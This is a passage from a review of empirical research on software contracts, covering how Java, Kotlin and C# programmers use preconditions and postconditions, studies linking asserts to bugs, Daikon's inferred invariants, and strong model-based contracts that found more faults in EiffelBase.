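Dietrich and colleagues classified 22,969 checks in ordinary Java code as preconditions, 112 as postconditions and 100 as class invariants. Their rules made this outcome almost certain, because every exception and every library call counted as a precondition, asserts were left unclassified, and only an annotation could count as a postcondition. As the researchers point out, preconditions would still lead by a wide margin if every assert were a postcondition, but their 99% share reflects the rules more than what Java programmers check.

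Ferreira and colleagues extended the same software to Android and analysed 2,390 open-source apps, 1,767 in Java and 623 in Kotlin, the language Google now prefers for Android. In the Java apps, 64% of the classified checks were preconditions and 23% were postconditions. In the Kotlin apps, however, postconditions were the most common at 39%, followed by class invariants at 32% and preconditions at 29%.

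The explanation is how they counted annotations, which made up 87% of all the checks in the latest versions of the apps. They counted an annotation on a parameter as a precondition, one on a field as a class invariant, and one on a method as a postcondition. The last rule works for `@NonNull`, which means that the method won't return null, but most annotations that Kotlin programmers put on methods don't constrain the result. These are the ten most common "postconditions" in the Kotlin apps.

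| Annotation | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `SuppressLint` | 2,289 | the code checker should not warn about this method |
| `VisibleForTesting` | 1,663 | the method is accessible only so that tests can use it |
| `RequiresApi`, `TargetApi` | 925 | the method needs a certain version of Android |
| `WorkerThread`, `MainThread`, `UiThread`, `AnyThread` | 1,458 | which threads may call the method |
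| `CallSuper` | 319 | a method that replaces this one must also call it |
| `ColorInt` | 237 | the result is a number that represents a colour |

Only `ColorInt` describes what the method returns. The thread and version annotations are closer to preconditions, since the caller has to comply with them, and `SuppressLint` isn't a contract at all. Excluding the nine annotations that don't describe a result leaves 921 of the 7,575 Kotlin postconditions, compared with 5,744 preconditions. The precondition count omits 901 calls to `require`, a standard Kotlin function for checking arguments, because the researchers classified it as an assertion. So Kotlin programmers write far more preconditions than postconditions, as Java programmers do.

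The count of null checks needs a similar correction. Ferreira and colleagues report that at least 78% of the preconditions in the Java apps concern null. This includes 14,983 uses of `@Nullable`, which marks an argument as possibly null and so rules nothing out. Without them, null checks still make up about 72% of the remaining preconditions. In the Kotlin apps the share is only 3%, because Kotlin's ordinary types already exclude null.

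### Exceptions that break the inheritance rule

When programmers write preconditions as exceptions, Java doesn't enforce Meyer's rule that a subclass must never strengthen a precondition, and they often break it. Dietrich and colleagues compared the checks in overriding methods with those in the methods they override. The subclass had a stronger precondition in 1,242 of 2,382 cases and a weaker one in only 40. Ferreira and colleagues found 232 stronger and three weaker preconditions among 610 cases in Android apps.

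Hibernate, a library that connects Java programs to databases, has a general class with a method that limits the number of results. This method throws no exception in the general class, but the version for the Ingres database throws one if the starting position is negative. The general class's documentation doesn't mention this, so a programmer who has read only that class can write code that works with other databases but fails with Ingres.

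Some of these cases cause no trouble. For example, the same comparison includes the exceptions in ASM's checking classes, which are meant to throw them.

### Do methods with asserts have fewer bugs?

*Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006) studied two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with more assertions for their size had fewer faults for their size, a statistically significant relationship. The study also found that assertions had uncovered a large percentage of the faults in the components' bug database. This second result is more useful because it shows assertions working as Hoare described, but it is evidence that they help people find bugs, not that they prevent them.

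Casalnuovo and colleagues tested the relationship on a much larger scale, with a two-stage statistical model. The first stage predicts whether a method has ever been part of a bug fix. They identified bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "error" in commit messages. The second stage predicts the number of bug fixes, using only methods with at least one assert and at least one fix. Both stages adjust for the number of lines added to the method and the number of developers who worked on it. Kochhar and Lo used the same model for Java.

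The first stage gave these results:

| | C and C++, original | C and C++, corrected | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods in the model | 909,421 | 1,689,229 | 1,903,098 |
| Coefficient for each assert | −0.079 | +0.032 | −0.032 |
| Change in the odds of a bug fix | 8% lower | 3% higher | 3% lower |

In the original study, asserts were associated with fewer bug fixes. After the correction, they were associated with slightly more, and Casalnuovo and colleagues concluded that there was "no evidence" that asserts outside test code affect defects. We can't tell which change reversed the association, because the researchers had both assigned asserts to the right functions and improved how they recognised bug fixes.

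The Java coefficient of −0.032 means that each additional assert in a method multiplies the odds that the method had a bug fix by e^(−0.032), or about 0.97. The odds are the chance that a method had a bug fix divided by the chance that it didn't. If 100 out of 1,000 similar methods have had a bug fix, the odds are 100 to 900, or 0.111. For methods with one more assert, the model predicts odds of 0.108, or about 97 out of 1,000 with a bug fix. Kochhar and Lo took the coefficient to mean that adding the first assert to a method reduces its number of bugs by 3.2%, but this stage of the model predicts whether a method had any bug fix, not how many.

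The model also does not single out the first assert, although both teams concluded that the first one matters most. The first bug fix, not the first assert, separates the model's two stages. Within each stage, the model gives the first assert the same effect as the fifth.

All three coefficients are statistically significant, but with more than a million methods even a trivial difference would be. In the corrected C and C++ data, the number of developers explained 10% of the variation in whether a function had a bug fix, and the number of asserts explained about 0.015%. The original study had also suggested that asserts help when many developers share a method, perhaps because developers can see from them what the code assumes, but that result changed sign too.

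*Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* (Counsell, Hall and colleagues, 2017) studied two commercial telecom systems written in Java. In the first, 8.69% of methods with asserts were defective, compared with 8.74% of those without. In the second, the figures were 13.78% and 11.23%. The paper describes this as limited support for the original C and C++ finding, but it is hard to see how these results support it at all. They also aren't a fair test of that finding, because they come from test classes, which the GitHub researchers had deliberately left out. Asserts in tests check for expected results rather than stating what the programmer assumes at that point in the program. The comparisons also don't adjust for method size, and longer methods tended to have more asserts.

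Even a large and stable correlation would not show that asserts prevent bugs, because the studies count a bug only after somebody has found and fixed it. A good assert exposes a hidden bug, which leads to a fix and raises the count. For this reason, Dietrich and colleagues consider the corrected, positive result more intuitive.

The bug also sometimes comes before the assert. In half of the MySQL and Linux commits, the programmer added the assert to support a bug fix. In the corrected data for all 69 projects, 22% of the changes that added asserts to functions were part of bug fixes. A regression on a method's whole history counts both the bug and the assert, regardless of which came first.

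In the Apache projects, developers who added an assert to a method had typically made 50% of all the changes to it, compared with 33% for those who didn't. The same pattern appeared in C and C++, and it remained after the correction. Developers who know a method well may make fewer mistakes in it with or without asserts, and none of the regressions adjusts for this. Asserts are also more common in C functions that call many important functions elsewhere in the program, where bugs may be more likely.

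Some of these influences make asserts look better than they are and others make them look worse. A coefficient near zero could therefore mean that asserts do nothing, or that they prevent many bugs and reveal about as many others.

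## What stronger contracts could they have written, and would those have caught more bugs?

Programmers could have written much stronger contracts, at least for data structures, and those contracts would have caught more bugs. The best evidence is an experiment on EiffelBase, in which testing found 103 faults with strengthened contracts and 48 with the original ones. Other studies ran a tool that proposes contracts and compared its proposals with what programmers had written. The results of these studies are harder to interpret, because many of the proposed contracts are wrong.

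### How Daikon infers a contract

Most of these studies use Daikon, a tool that works from recordings of a running program. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes its five-step process.

1. A companion tool adds code to the program that records the values of variables whenever a routine starts or returns. These include the arguments, the result and the object's fields.
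2. Somebody runs the program, usually on its tests.
3. Daikon takes 75 templates, such as "x is not null", "x is at most y" and "this list is sorted", and fills them in with the recorded variables. It also uses expressions that may appear nowhere in the program, such as the array element at a recorded position.
4. It discards every condition that was false in any recorded run.
5. It removes conditions that could easily have held by chance, and conditions that follow from others on the list.

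The conditions that survive at a routine's entry are its proposed preconditions, and those that survive at its exit are its proposed postconditions.

Suppose a test of the bank account makes three deposits.

| Call | `sum` | `old balance` | `balance` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

After the first call, `old balance = 0` and `balance = sum` are both still possible. The second call rules them out. The conditions that survive all three calls include `balance = old balance + sum`, which is the Eiffel postcondition, but also `sum > 0` and `balance > old balance`. Those two are wrong, because the contract allows a deposit of zero and the test never tried one. (A real recording would have to be much longer, or Daikon would put most of these patterns down to chance.)

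Ernst and colleagues give a similar example from a stack that stores its elements in an array. Daikon correctly inferred that `isFull` returns true exactly when the top element is in the array's last position. It also reported that no element on the stack is ever null, which was true only because the tests never put a null there. Ernst and colleagues still consider that report useful because it points to a gap in the tests.

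### What Daikon proposed for four C# projects

Schiller and colleagues used Daikon to estimate which contracts C# developers could have written. They built Celeriac, a recording tool for .NET programs, and applied it to one component from each of the four projects they had examined closely. They ran tests for two of the components, used Mishra Reader as a normal user would, and ran sample programs for the Labs Framework.

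Daikon proposed almost 5,800 clauses for Sando's indexing component, which has 2,300 lines of code. Frame conditions made up 27% to 46% of the proposals, depending on the component. Excluding these, 34% to 57% of the inferred clauses were application-specific, compared with 8% to 24% of the clauses that developers had written in the same projects.

This comparison makes the developers look worse than they should. The application-specific group includes clauses that require a variable to always have one particular value, which made up 8% to 15% of all proposals. Schiller and colleagues attribute these clauses to the limited test runs. For example, they ran Mishra Reader with only one username and password, but a contract requiring every user to have the same password would be wrong. The last column of this table excludes these clauses from the researchers' counts.

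| Application-specific share of clauses | Written by developers | Inferred, no frame conditions | Inferred, no frame conditions or constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs Framework | 21% | 34% | 25% |
| Mishra Reader | 18% | 45% | 28% |
| Sando | 8% | 57% | 47% |
| Quick Graph | 24% | 37% | 24% |

The gap disappears for Quick Graph and nearly disappears for the Labs Framework. It remains very large for Sando, whose developers used contracts almost entirely to check that data was present. One choice by the researchers works in the opposite direction. They counted proposed clauses of the form "if x exists, then its field is not null" as null checks, although they had counted such clauses in the developers' contracts as implications.

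Two of the proposals for Sando show what its developers had left out.

```csharp
// The number of references is no lower than before the call
this.Reader.GetRefCount() >= Contract.OldValue(this.Reader.GetRefCount())

// The indexer is unusable exactly when the program has disposed of it
(this._disposed == true) == (this.IsUsable == false)
```

The first is a fairly weak state update, since a method that should increase the count but doesn't would still satisfy it. The second relates two fields that must always agree. Daikon also found related conditions, such as that an unusable indexer has no list of term positions. A programmer who broke one of these connections while changing the class would get an error at that point, rather than later when another part of the program tried to use the indexer.

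State updates were rare even among the inferred contracts, making up at most 3% for any component. Sando's extra application-specific clauses came mostly from conditions about an object's state (11% of its proposals) and implications (9%).

Schiller and colleagues also describe the postconditions Daikon proposes for a method that adds an entry to a dictionary, a data structure that stores a value under each key. The dictionary must have grown by one, all the old keys must still be there, and all the old values must still be there. These postconditions are much better than a null check, but they don't fully specify the method. Suppose the dictionary stores 1 under A and 2 under B, and the program adds 3 under C. A faulty method could swap the first two values and still satisfy all three conditions.

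In Quick Graph, the developer's own contracts were often more expressive than Daikon's. They call helper methods with arguments, and Daikon can't generate clauses that do this. So its output omits some contracts that people could have written.

### How many of the proposals were right?

Eiffel allows a more direct comparison because its programmers already write contracts. Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, applied Daikon to 25 Eiffel classes, some from widely used libraries and some written by students. They used CITADEL, a tool that records Eiffel programs for Daikon.

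Daikon inferred more than 19,500 clauses, about a third of which were incorrect or irrelevant. The rest outnumbered the clauses programmers had written by about five to one, but included only about 60% of the programmers' clauses.

Schiller and colleagues blame most of the uninteresting proposals on CITADEL, which doesn't specify which variables are worth comparing. Daikon may therefore propose that somebody's age is smaller than their account number. Schiller and colleagues point to earlier work in which fewer than 10% of the inferred contracts were incorrect. Ernst and colleagues likewise report that a static checker could prove over 95% of Daikon's proposals for a set of Java programs. But a condition can be provably true of the code and still be irrelevant.

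Later evidence is much less favourable to Daikon. In *Are My Invariants Valid?*, Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019) used an extended version of Celeriac, Schiller and colleagues' recording tool, on seven large C# projects. They randomly picked 35 methods with at least two proposed preconditions and two proposed postconditions, and had two experienced programmers judge the proposals for each method. Of the 499 proposals, only 30% were valid, while 40% were incorrect and 30% had nothing to do with the method.

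One of the methods adds a number to a counter, much as `deposit` adds money to an account. The tests called it only once for each counter, so Daikon proposed that the counter must be zero before the call and equal to the added number afterwards. In the bank account example, the second deposit ruled out both of these conditions. For another method, Daikon proposed that every item in a list of permitted names was either "Name" or "ToString", because the tests used no others.

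The raters found that nearly all the valid proposals were very simple, such as null checks and comparisons with small numbers, and that complex proposals were nearly always wrong. Schiller and colleagues had classified their proposals by form without checking by hand how many were true, so this result weakens the case that developers had overlooked large numbers of expressive contracts. A Mishra Reader developer later reviewed some of Schiller and colleagues' proposals and marked more as false than they accepted. Thirty-five methods is a small sample, but they came from real projects with substantial test suites, so poor testing is unlikely to explain the result.

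Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring Better Contracts*, also found that existing tools mostly proposed simple assertions, "the very ones that programmers find easy to write". Their tool uses the simple contracts programmers have already written to infer more complex ones. On a library of standard data structures, it inferred 75% of the contracts needed for a complete specification.

### What the code does and what it should do

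Even if a tool proposed only contracts that were true of the code, they could fail to expose its bugs. Meyer (2017) argues in *Fourteen years of software engineering at ETH Zurich* that contracts obtained only by inference would describe "the program as it is, bugs included." A contract is supposed to provide an independent standard for judging the code, but code automatically meets a standard derived from it.

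For the faulty deposit method that always adds 1, Daikon would propose `balance = old balance + 1`, which the method would always satisfy. Daikon would discard the correct postcondition after the first deposit of any amount other than 1.

Meyer concludes that programmers should write preconditions and postconditions themselves. He would leave tools to supply the intermediate conditions that a verifier needs, especially loop invariants, which must hold on each iteration of a loop. *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) describes a method that derives candidate loop invariants from the programmer's postcondition.

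This is a strong argument against accepting inferred contracts automatically, but a weaker one when a programmer reads the proposals first, since anyone who saw `balance = old balance + 1` would probably notice the bug. Meyer also cites the 2009 comparison as showing that written and inferred contracts are "largely disjoint", which is only partly right. Daikon recovered about 60% of the written clauses, but these made up only about 12% of its relevant proposals, because it produced five times as many relevant clauses as programmers had written.

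Meyer's argument also limits what Schiller and colleagues can conclude about the contracts developers "could have written". When Daikon proposes a condition, we know that it can be written in the notation and that it held in the recorded runs. We can't tell whether a developer should have written it without knowing what the method was meant to do.

Language models can use comments and names as well as code, so they may have some evidence of what the programmer intended. Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich (2026), in *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol*, present an Eiffel tool that gives a model a routine's code, opening comment and existing contracts, and asks for further clauses. Their experiments tested how well the tool repairs faulty code when the contracts are already correct, so they don't measure the quality of the contracts it proposes. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) evaluates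 contracts written by language models by comparing them with a reference function that defines the right output for every valid input. This standard is independent of the code under test, but somebody has to supply the reference function.

### Writing contracts with a model

In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012) wrote strong contracts by hand and measured how many more bugs these contracts caught. They call the contracts model-based, where a model is a mathematical description of an object's contents that leaves out how the program stores them.

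The model of a linked list consists of the sequence of elements and `index`, the position of a cursor that moves along the list. The cursor can also be before the first element, at position 0, or after the last one. The researchers wrote a library of sequences, sets, maps and similar structures in ordinary Eiffel, along with functions that compute an object's model from its stored data. The computer can therefore check these contracts at run time like any others.

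The routine `merge_right` inserts a second list into the current one, just after the cursor. If the list contains the letters b, a, r, t with the cursor on the r, merging in o, n, e should produce b, a, r, o, n, e, t. Its precondition in EiffelBase required that the cursor not be past the end, that the other list exist, and that it be a different list from the current one. This was its postcondition:

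```eiffel
    ensure
        count = old count + old other.count
        index = old index
```

The postcondition requires that the lengths add up and that the cursor stay where it was. It doesn't restrict the letters, so a list of seven copies of b would satisfy it.

Polikarpova and colleagues kept the precondition and replaced the postcondition.

```eiffel
    modify
        sequence
    ensure
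        sequence = old (sequence.front (index)
                        + other.sequence
                        + sequence.tail (index + 1))
```

The plus signs join sequences end to end. The new sequence must consist of the old elements up to the cursor, then all the elements of the other list, then the remaining old elements. The `modify` line is a frame condition that allows the routine to change only the current list's sequence, so the cursor must stay put and the other list must keep its contents. Eiffel has no `modify` keyword, so the researchers wrote a tool that turns these lines into ordinary postconditions.

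The new contract exposed a real bug. When the cursor was before the first element, `merge_right` inserted the other list in the wrong place. Merging u, n into f, o, l, d should have produced "unfold" but produced "funold".

| Condition | "unfold" (correct) | "funold" (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| The length is 4 + 2 | holds | holds |
| The cursor is still at position 0 | holds | holds |
| The sequence is the other list followed by the old one | holds | fails |

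The method also lets programmers tell when they have written enough. Polikarpova and colleagues call a postcondition and its frame condition complete if, for any starting state of the model, they allow only one final state. The new contract for `merge_right` is complete, while the old one allowed any letters. A complete contract can still be incorrect, because the one final state it allows may be the wrong one.

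Programmers can add class invariants that link the model to the stored data. In the linked list, for example, the last storage cell must hold the last element of the sequence. This invariant catches routines that damage the object's internal data even if their visible results look right.

### Twice as many faults

Polikarpova and colleagues rewrote the postconditions and invariants of 21 EiffelBase classes without changing the code. They worked out what each routine should do from the code, its comments and its old contracts, and from their general knowledge of data structures. When it was unclear whether some behaviour was allowed, they allowed it.

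They also kept nearly all the preconditions. The testing tool, AutoTest, calls routines at random with arguments that satisfy their preconditions, so changing the preconditions would have changed which tests were valid. The exceptions were 12 routines that insert nodes into trees, whose preconditions they strengthened to stop a tree from becoming a loop.

AutoTest then tested each class for 30 sessions of 80 minutes with each set of contracts, running nearly 87 million test cases in total.

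| | Original contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine faults traced directly to the code | 48 | 103 |
| Of these, found with this set only | 7 | 62 |
| Failures caused by earlier, undetected damage to an object | 12 | 1 |
| Mistakes in the contracts themselves | 15 | 0 |

The two sets found 110 different faults between them. EiffelBase's developers confirmed 107 of these as bugs to fix, so almost all of them were faults by the developers' standards as well as the researchers'. The strong contracts missed seven faults, four of them because the stricter tree preconditions ruled out the calls that would have exposed them.

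More testing with the original contracts would not have found the 62 additional faults, because those contracts could not detect any of them. Testing with the original contracts also stopped finding new faults sooner. Depending on the class, a typical session with strong contracts took between 13 seconds and 20 minutes to find more faults than a whole session with the original contracts found.

Much of the improvement came from postconditions. They accounted for 42% of contract violations under the strong contracts, compared with 11% under the originals. One fault was in a routine that stores a value at a given position in an array, extending the array if necessary. The original postcondition checked only that the new value was in place. The strong one specified every position, which revealed that the routine sometimes failed to initialize one of the elements in between.

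Frame conditions and the other special annotations exposed 11 faults. Programmers rarely write frame conditions by hand because listing everything a routine leaves unchanged is tedious. With a model, they only have to list the few parts that may change.

The strong version had only about 1% more preconditions, postconditions and invariants in total than the original, though the number of postcondition clauses rose from 985 to 1,066. Counting clauses alone would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

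### What the stronger contracts cost

The new contracts took about one person-month to write, plus a week of preliminary testing to correct them. Polikarpova and colleagues calculate that this work found about four faults per working day. That figure includes 41 faults that the original contracts also found, so the extra work found about two and a half new faults per day. This still seems worth the effort for a library that many other programs rely on.

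The stronger contracts had about the same number of clauses but were longer. The specification grew from 8,432 to 19,281 tokens (names, numbers and symbols), or from 0.20 to 0.46 tokens per token of code. The researchers compare this with test-driven development, where programmers commonly write 0.4 to 1.0 lines of tests per line of code, and with correctness proofs, which need at least 1.5 elements of specification per element of code.

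The effect on running time was surprisingly small. Checking the sequence condition means going through the whole list, while checking the length may take only one comparison. Even so, AutoTest ran about as many test cases with the strong contracts (44.4 million) as with the originals (42.5 million). Polikarpova and colleagues suggest this is because random testing mostly creates small data structures. Going through a million-element list at every call could be very slow, so the result doesn't justify leaving these checks on in a finished product.

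### Beyond data structures

Lists, sets and trees are unusually easy to specify because mathematicians already have names for what these structures contain, and programmers largely agree on what inserting or removing an element should do. It is much harder to write a complete postcondition for a search engine that should return the most relevant results. Polikarpova and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of software might be more difficult or require an extension of their method. They suggest that programmers could write useful partial models for systems such as a cash machine or a flight scheduler, but did not test this.

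Nine of the 21 classes, all of them queues or iterators (objects that step through a collection), yielded no additional faults. The gains were largest for sets and trees. Two of the three set classes inherit most of their code from lists, and code that is correct for a list can be wrong for a set. For example, the inherited equality test treated two sets as different if they held the same elements in a different order. Libraries that don't build sets out of lists may have fewer bugs of this kind.

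EiffelBase's history may also have favoured the strong contracts. The library had been in use for more than 20 years, and researchers had already tested it with AutoTest using its ordinary contracts. Some of the bugs those contracts could detect had probably been fixed before the experiment.

Other projects may gain more, however, because EiffelBase's original contracts were better than most. They had nearly one postcondition clause for each public routine, and many clauses related the result to the earlier state. A typical C# project, whose contracts mostly check for null, has more room for improvement.

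Polikarpova and colleagues also tried their method on nine classes from DSA, a C# library with no contracts. A bachelor's student spent eight hours learning the method and about 50 hours writing the contracts, which the researchers judged about as good as their own. Pex, a Microsoft testing tool, then found nine faults in about 12 hours. This suggests that non-experts can write strong contracts, at least with experts available to check them. But the original programmers never confirmed the faults. The researchers also had no ordinary contracts to compare with, so we can't tell how many of the nine faults a simpler set would have caught. And DSA is another library of data structures, so the trial extends the result to a second language but not to a different kind of program.

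## Why do programmers stop at simple checks?

If a student can learn to write strong contracts in eight hours, most programmers could probably write stronger ones than they do. Schiller and colleagues mainly blame the effort of writing clauses, the available tools and a lack of training. Running time, the notation and the number of null checks may also contribute.

Much of the evidence comes from a questionnaire answered by the developers of four C# projects and from interviews with two of them. That is too few people to rank the explanations. But when a tool let two developers insert a contract with one click, they still chose mostly null checks, which counts against the idea that programmers stop at simple checks just to save typing.

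The four projects used contracts for different purposes. The last two columns give the share of clauses that Schiller and colleagues classified as application-specific rather than common-case or repetitive.

| Project | Main use of contracts | Microsoft's static checker | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs Framework | static checking | on by default | 18% | 29% |
| Mishra Reader | debugging multithreaded code | not used | 13% | 29% |
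| Sando | catching errors early at run time | not used | 9% | 0% |
| Quick Graph | documentation and testing | not used | 19% | 47% |

### Is it the effort?

Thorough contracts take a lot of writing. *Automatic Contract Insertion with CCBot* (Carr, Logozzo and Payer, 2016) describes a tool that inserts contracts into C# code. In one 3,000-line project, the tool reached its maximum coverage after adding 642 contracts, about one for every five lines, compared with one for every 80 lines in the 90 C# projects.

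Project authors accepted 22 of the contracts that CCBot inserted. But the tool only adds conditions that Microsoft's static checker can derive from the code, and these mostly prevent errors such as following a null reference or reading past the end of an array. So it saves programmers from writing simple checks, but they still have to write the harder clauses themselves.

Schiller and colleagues tried to make the harder clauses easy to add as well. They built the Contract Inserter, an add-in for Microsoft's Visual Studio editor that lists Daikon's proposals next to the code. A developer could click to insert a proposal as a contract or documentation, or to dismiss it as false or an implementation detail. One developer from Mishra Reader and one from Sando each used it for about an hour on a component of their own project.

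| Inserted clauses | Mishra Reader | Sando |
|---|---|---|
| Not null | 11 | 25 |
| Not blank or not empty | 0 | 5 |
| A number is valid or not negative | 1 | 2 |
| State of an object | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 35 |

Presence checks therefore made up 41 of the 48 clauses (85%). The developers had plenty of other proposals to choose from. Even excluding the frame conditions, null checks made up only about 46% of Daikon's proposals for the Mishra Reader component and 30% for Sando's.

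Many of the other proposals were probably not worth inserting. In the C# study by Hellendoorn and colleagues, nearly all the complex proposals were wrong. The Mishra Reader developer marked 28 proposals as false, including eight asserting that a value never changes. The Sando developer mistakenly accepted one of this kind, a precondition requiring a piece of text to always be the same.

The Mishra Reader developer also rejected proposals that they considered true. They wanted contracts only on public methods and didn't want to slow the program down or clutter the code. The developer still said no when the interviewers asked about adding the contracts with checking switched off, which Code Contracts allows. Schiller and colleagues found this inconsistent, because the project used contracts to debug multithreaded code. When two threads interfere, the mistake may be visible only inside private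 methods.

The Sando developer chose preconditions by asking how other people could call the method incorrectly, and postconditions by asking how the current code or a future version could fail. These sensible questions lead to a list of things that could go wrong rather than a description of what the method should do. The developer added one class invariant, a null check, and later removed it. The session revealed a misleading method name and some ways callers could misuse classes, but no bugs.

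Neither developer started using contracts for anything new. An hour with an unfamiliar tool may not be enough to change a developer's habits, and a quirk in how Daikon handled equal values kept nearly all implications off the list. Still, the developers had to type almost nothing, and they chose contracts much like the ones programmers write by hand.

### Is a stronger clause harder to judge?

A programmer can often tell at a glance whether an argument may be null, but the Mishra Reader developer had to read the whole class to judge proposals about an object's fields.

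In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues tested how well people judge Daikon's proposals. Thirty students at two South Korean universities each received a printout of one Java class, which was a stack, a matrix or a polynomial. They first wrote five conditions of their own to get to know the code, then had 35 or 60 minutes to mark between 84 and 127 proposed postconditions and class invariants as correct or incorrect. The study left out preconditions because whether one is right depends on what the programmer intended, which the students couldn't know.

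The researchers tried to break each proposal with 100,000 generated tests, then with 24 hours of further random testing, and finally by hand, and treated those that survived as correct. Depending on the class and university, students on average misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct proposals and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones. The undergraduates who had the stack did worst on incorrect proposals, recognising on average only about 12 of the 30.

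One wrong condition Daikon proposed was that the routine for reading the top element of the stack returns null exactly when the stack is empty. The routine does return null for an empty stack, but it also returns null when the top element is itself null. Someone who knows what a stack is for could easily miss this case.

Staats and colleagues couldn't find out what made some proposals harder than others. The length of the condition, the student's grades and years of programming experience all correlated at most weakly with the results. The students also had an easier task than a working programmer, because they could assume the code was correct and only had to compare each condition with it.

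Nimmer and Ernst reached a much more encouraging conclusion in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002). They gave 41 programmers, most of them graduate students, up to an hour per class to add the conditions that the static checker ESC/Java needed to verify that the class could not crash. Each person worked on two of three small data structures. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without help, with Daikon's proposed conditions already inserted in the code, or with Houdini, a tool that guesses conditions and silently keeps those that ESC/Java can prove.

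Nobody finished the hardest class, a queue. For the other two, 36% of attempts without help succeeded, compared with 71% of attempts with either tool (p = 0.03). Wrong proposals did little harm. When Daikon ran on a tiny set of tests, only 37% to 65% of its proposals were correct, depending on the class, but the programmers who got them were no slower than the others. Most people who used Daikon said wrong proposals were easy to remove.

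The programmers in this experiment had a checker that warned them about conditions it couldn't prove, while the students in South Korea worked only on paper. This probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. It also suggests that the C# developers might have accepted more of the stronger clauses if the Contract Inserter had shown which ones were wrong. The Mishra Reader developer asked for something similar, the recorded values behind each proposal.

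A checker can't always show whether a property holds in general, though. One of the classes groups elements into trees, and in its smaller test sets every parent happened to have a lower number than its child. The textbook diagrams showed the same pattern, so some programmers mistook it for a rule and spent time trying to prove it.

### Is it the running time?

Running time matters for some clauses, but it can't explain why programmers leave out a postcondition like `balance = old balance + sum`, which takes one addition and one comparison to check.

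Checking a clause about a whole collection can take much longer than the operation being checked. Quick Graph includes a binary heap, a structure that keeps its elements partly sorted so that a program can quickly find the smallest or largest. Adding an element to a heap of a million takes at most about 20 steps, but checking that the whole heap is in order takes about a million comparisons. Quick Graph's developer wrote precise invariants for this class and for one of the graph classes, but switched them off by default because checking them was so slow. Schiller and colleagues' count omits these invariants, so it slightly understates how much this developer specified.

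Developers can also turn checks off before releasing a program, as Sando's do. The Mishra Reader developer had this option and still didn't want the extra contracts. So running time was at most part of their objection.

### Do the tools reward stronger contracts?

When a contract is checked at run time, every clause can catch a mistake, even if the rest of the contract is incomplete. Barnett and colleagues included runtime checking in Spec# for this reason. They expected programmers to need a long time to learn to write contracts good enough for static checking, and wanted to give them some benefit from the start.

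Static checking can make a strong clause more trouble than a weak one, such as a null check. For example, a good postcondition for a method that adds an entry to a dictionary would require that all the old entries are still there. Microsoft's checker for Code Contracts doesn't reason about the individual elements of a collection, so it warns that it can't prove the clause. The programmer then has to work out why, suppress the warning, and perhaps write a weaker clause that the checker can use elsewhere.

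Mishra Reader's team didn't use the checker because they found it slow and got too many false warnings. Barnett and colleagues saw a similar reaction to Spec#. Programmers who watched a demonstration often developed "a romantic enthusiasm that does not correspond to verification reality" and became discouraged when they tried to verify their own code.

Of the four projects, Quick Graph had the largest share of application-specific clauses, and its developer used contracts with the testing tool Pex. The Labs Framework, which used the static checker, was close behind for preconditions. Schiller and colleagues suggest that using demanding tools may lead programmers to write richer contracts, or that people who like writing contracts may also like demanding tools.

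Quick Graph looks like a case of the second. Its developer also worked on Pex, and a member of the Code Contracts team corrected some of the contracts. In the Labs Framework, the checker led the developer to write only 18 frame conditions, which Schiller and colleagues counted as common-case. The share of postconditions that were application-specific was the same in the Labs Framework as in Mishra Reader, which didn't use the checker.

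Nimmer and Ernst's experiment is better evidence that tools can lead to richer specifications, because the researchers decided who got which tool. They divided the number of correct conditions in each solution (after minimal repairs, if it was unfinished) by the smallest number that would satisfy ESC/Java. The ratio was 1.25 for people with Houdini or no help, and 1.75 for people who had Daikon's proposals from a good set of tests. For the stack, which needed at least 23 conditions, these ratios would mean about 29 and 40 conditions. Many Daikon users ended up with full specifications of what each method does, although the task didn't require them.

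These programmers started with Daikon's proposals in their code and had to remove the bad ones, whereas the two C# developers had to add the good ones. People may keep a correct condition they would never have bothered to insert. The experiment can't separate this effect from ESC/Java's help, but either would be a reason to change how tools present their suggestions.

### Training and notation

Sando's team adopted contracts after one of its main contributors saw a webinar about them. The developer whom Schiller and colleagues interviewed didn't know that Code Contracts had a static checker. The team used contracts like ordinary assertions and wrote no class invariants. In one place they checked every element of a collection with a general C# search method, apparently unaware that Code Contracts had its own "for all" method.

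Lack of knowledge is therefore a good explanation for some of what Sando's contracts omit. A short introduction might not fix this, though, since the developer saw many proposed invariants and kept none. The student who wrote strong contracts for the DSA library had learned a method for deciding what a contract should contain, not just which features exist.

Better tools can make up for some missing skill. Schiller (2014), in *Reducing the Usability Barrier to Specification and Verification*, separates the difficulty of stating precisely what a program should do from the difficulty that badly designed tools add. In one of Schiller's studies, relatively low-skilled freelancers wrote verified specifications more productively with an interface designed to help them than with a traditional one.

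Notation sometimes causes serious trouble. In Nimmer and Ernst's experiment, everyone failed on the queue, which stores its elements in an array and continues at the beginning when it reaches the end. The live elements may therefore be in the middle of the array or split between its two ends. ESC/Java needed an invariant stating that every unused position is null, which meant writing a "for all" with separate cases for the two arrangements. A helper function such as `is_unused (i)` would have made the condition much easier to read, but ESC/Java's notation didn't allow function calls in conditions, a feature several programmers asked for.

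C# programmers don't have this limitation, and they also have "for all". The notation could express the clauses that Mishra Reader's developers left out, but they didn't use "for all". They checked items before adding them to a collection, which partly ensures that the collection is valid without checking it all again. But nothing verified that they had checked every item, and later changes to an item could still make the collection invalid.

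### Is it reasonable to stop at null checks?

A null check is quick to write and doesn't require the programmer to work out exactly what a method should return. It also guards against a very common failure. Barnett and colleagues call null references "the bane of object-oriented programming" and found that excluding null was the most common specification.

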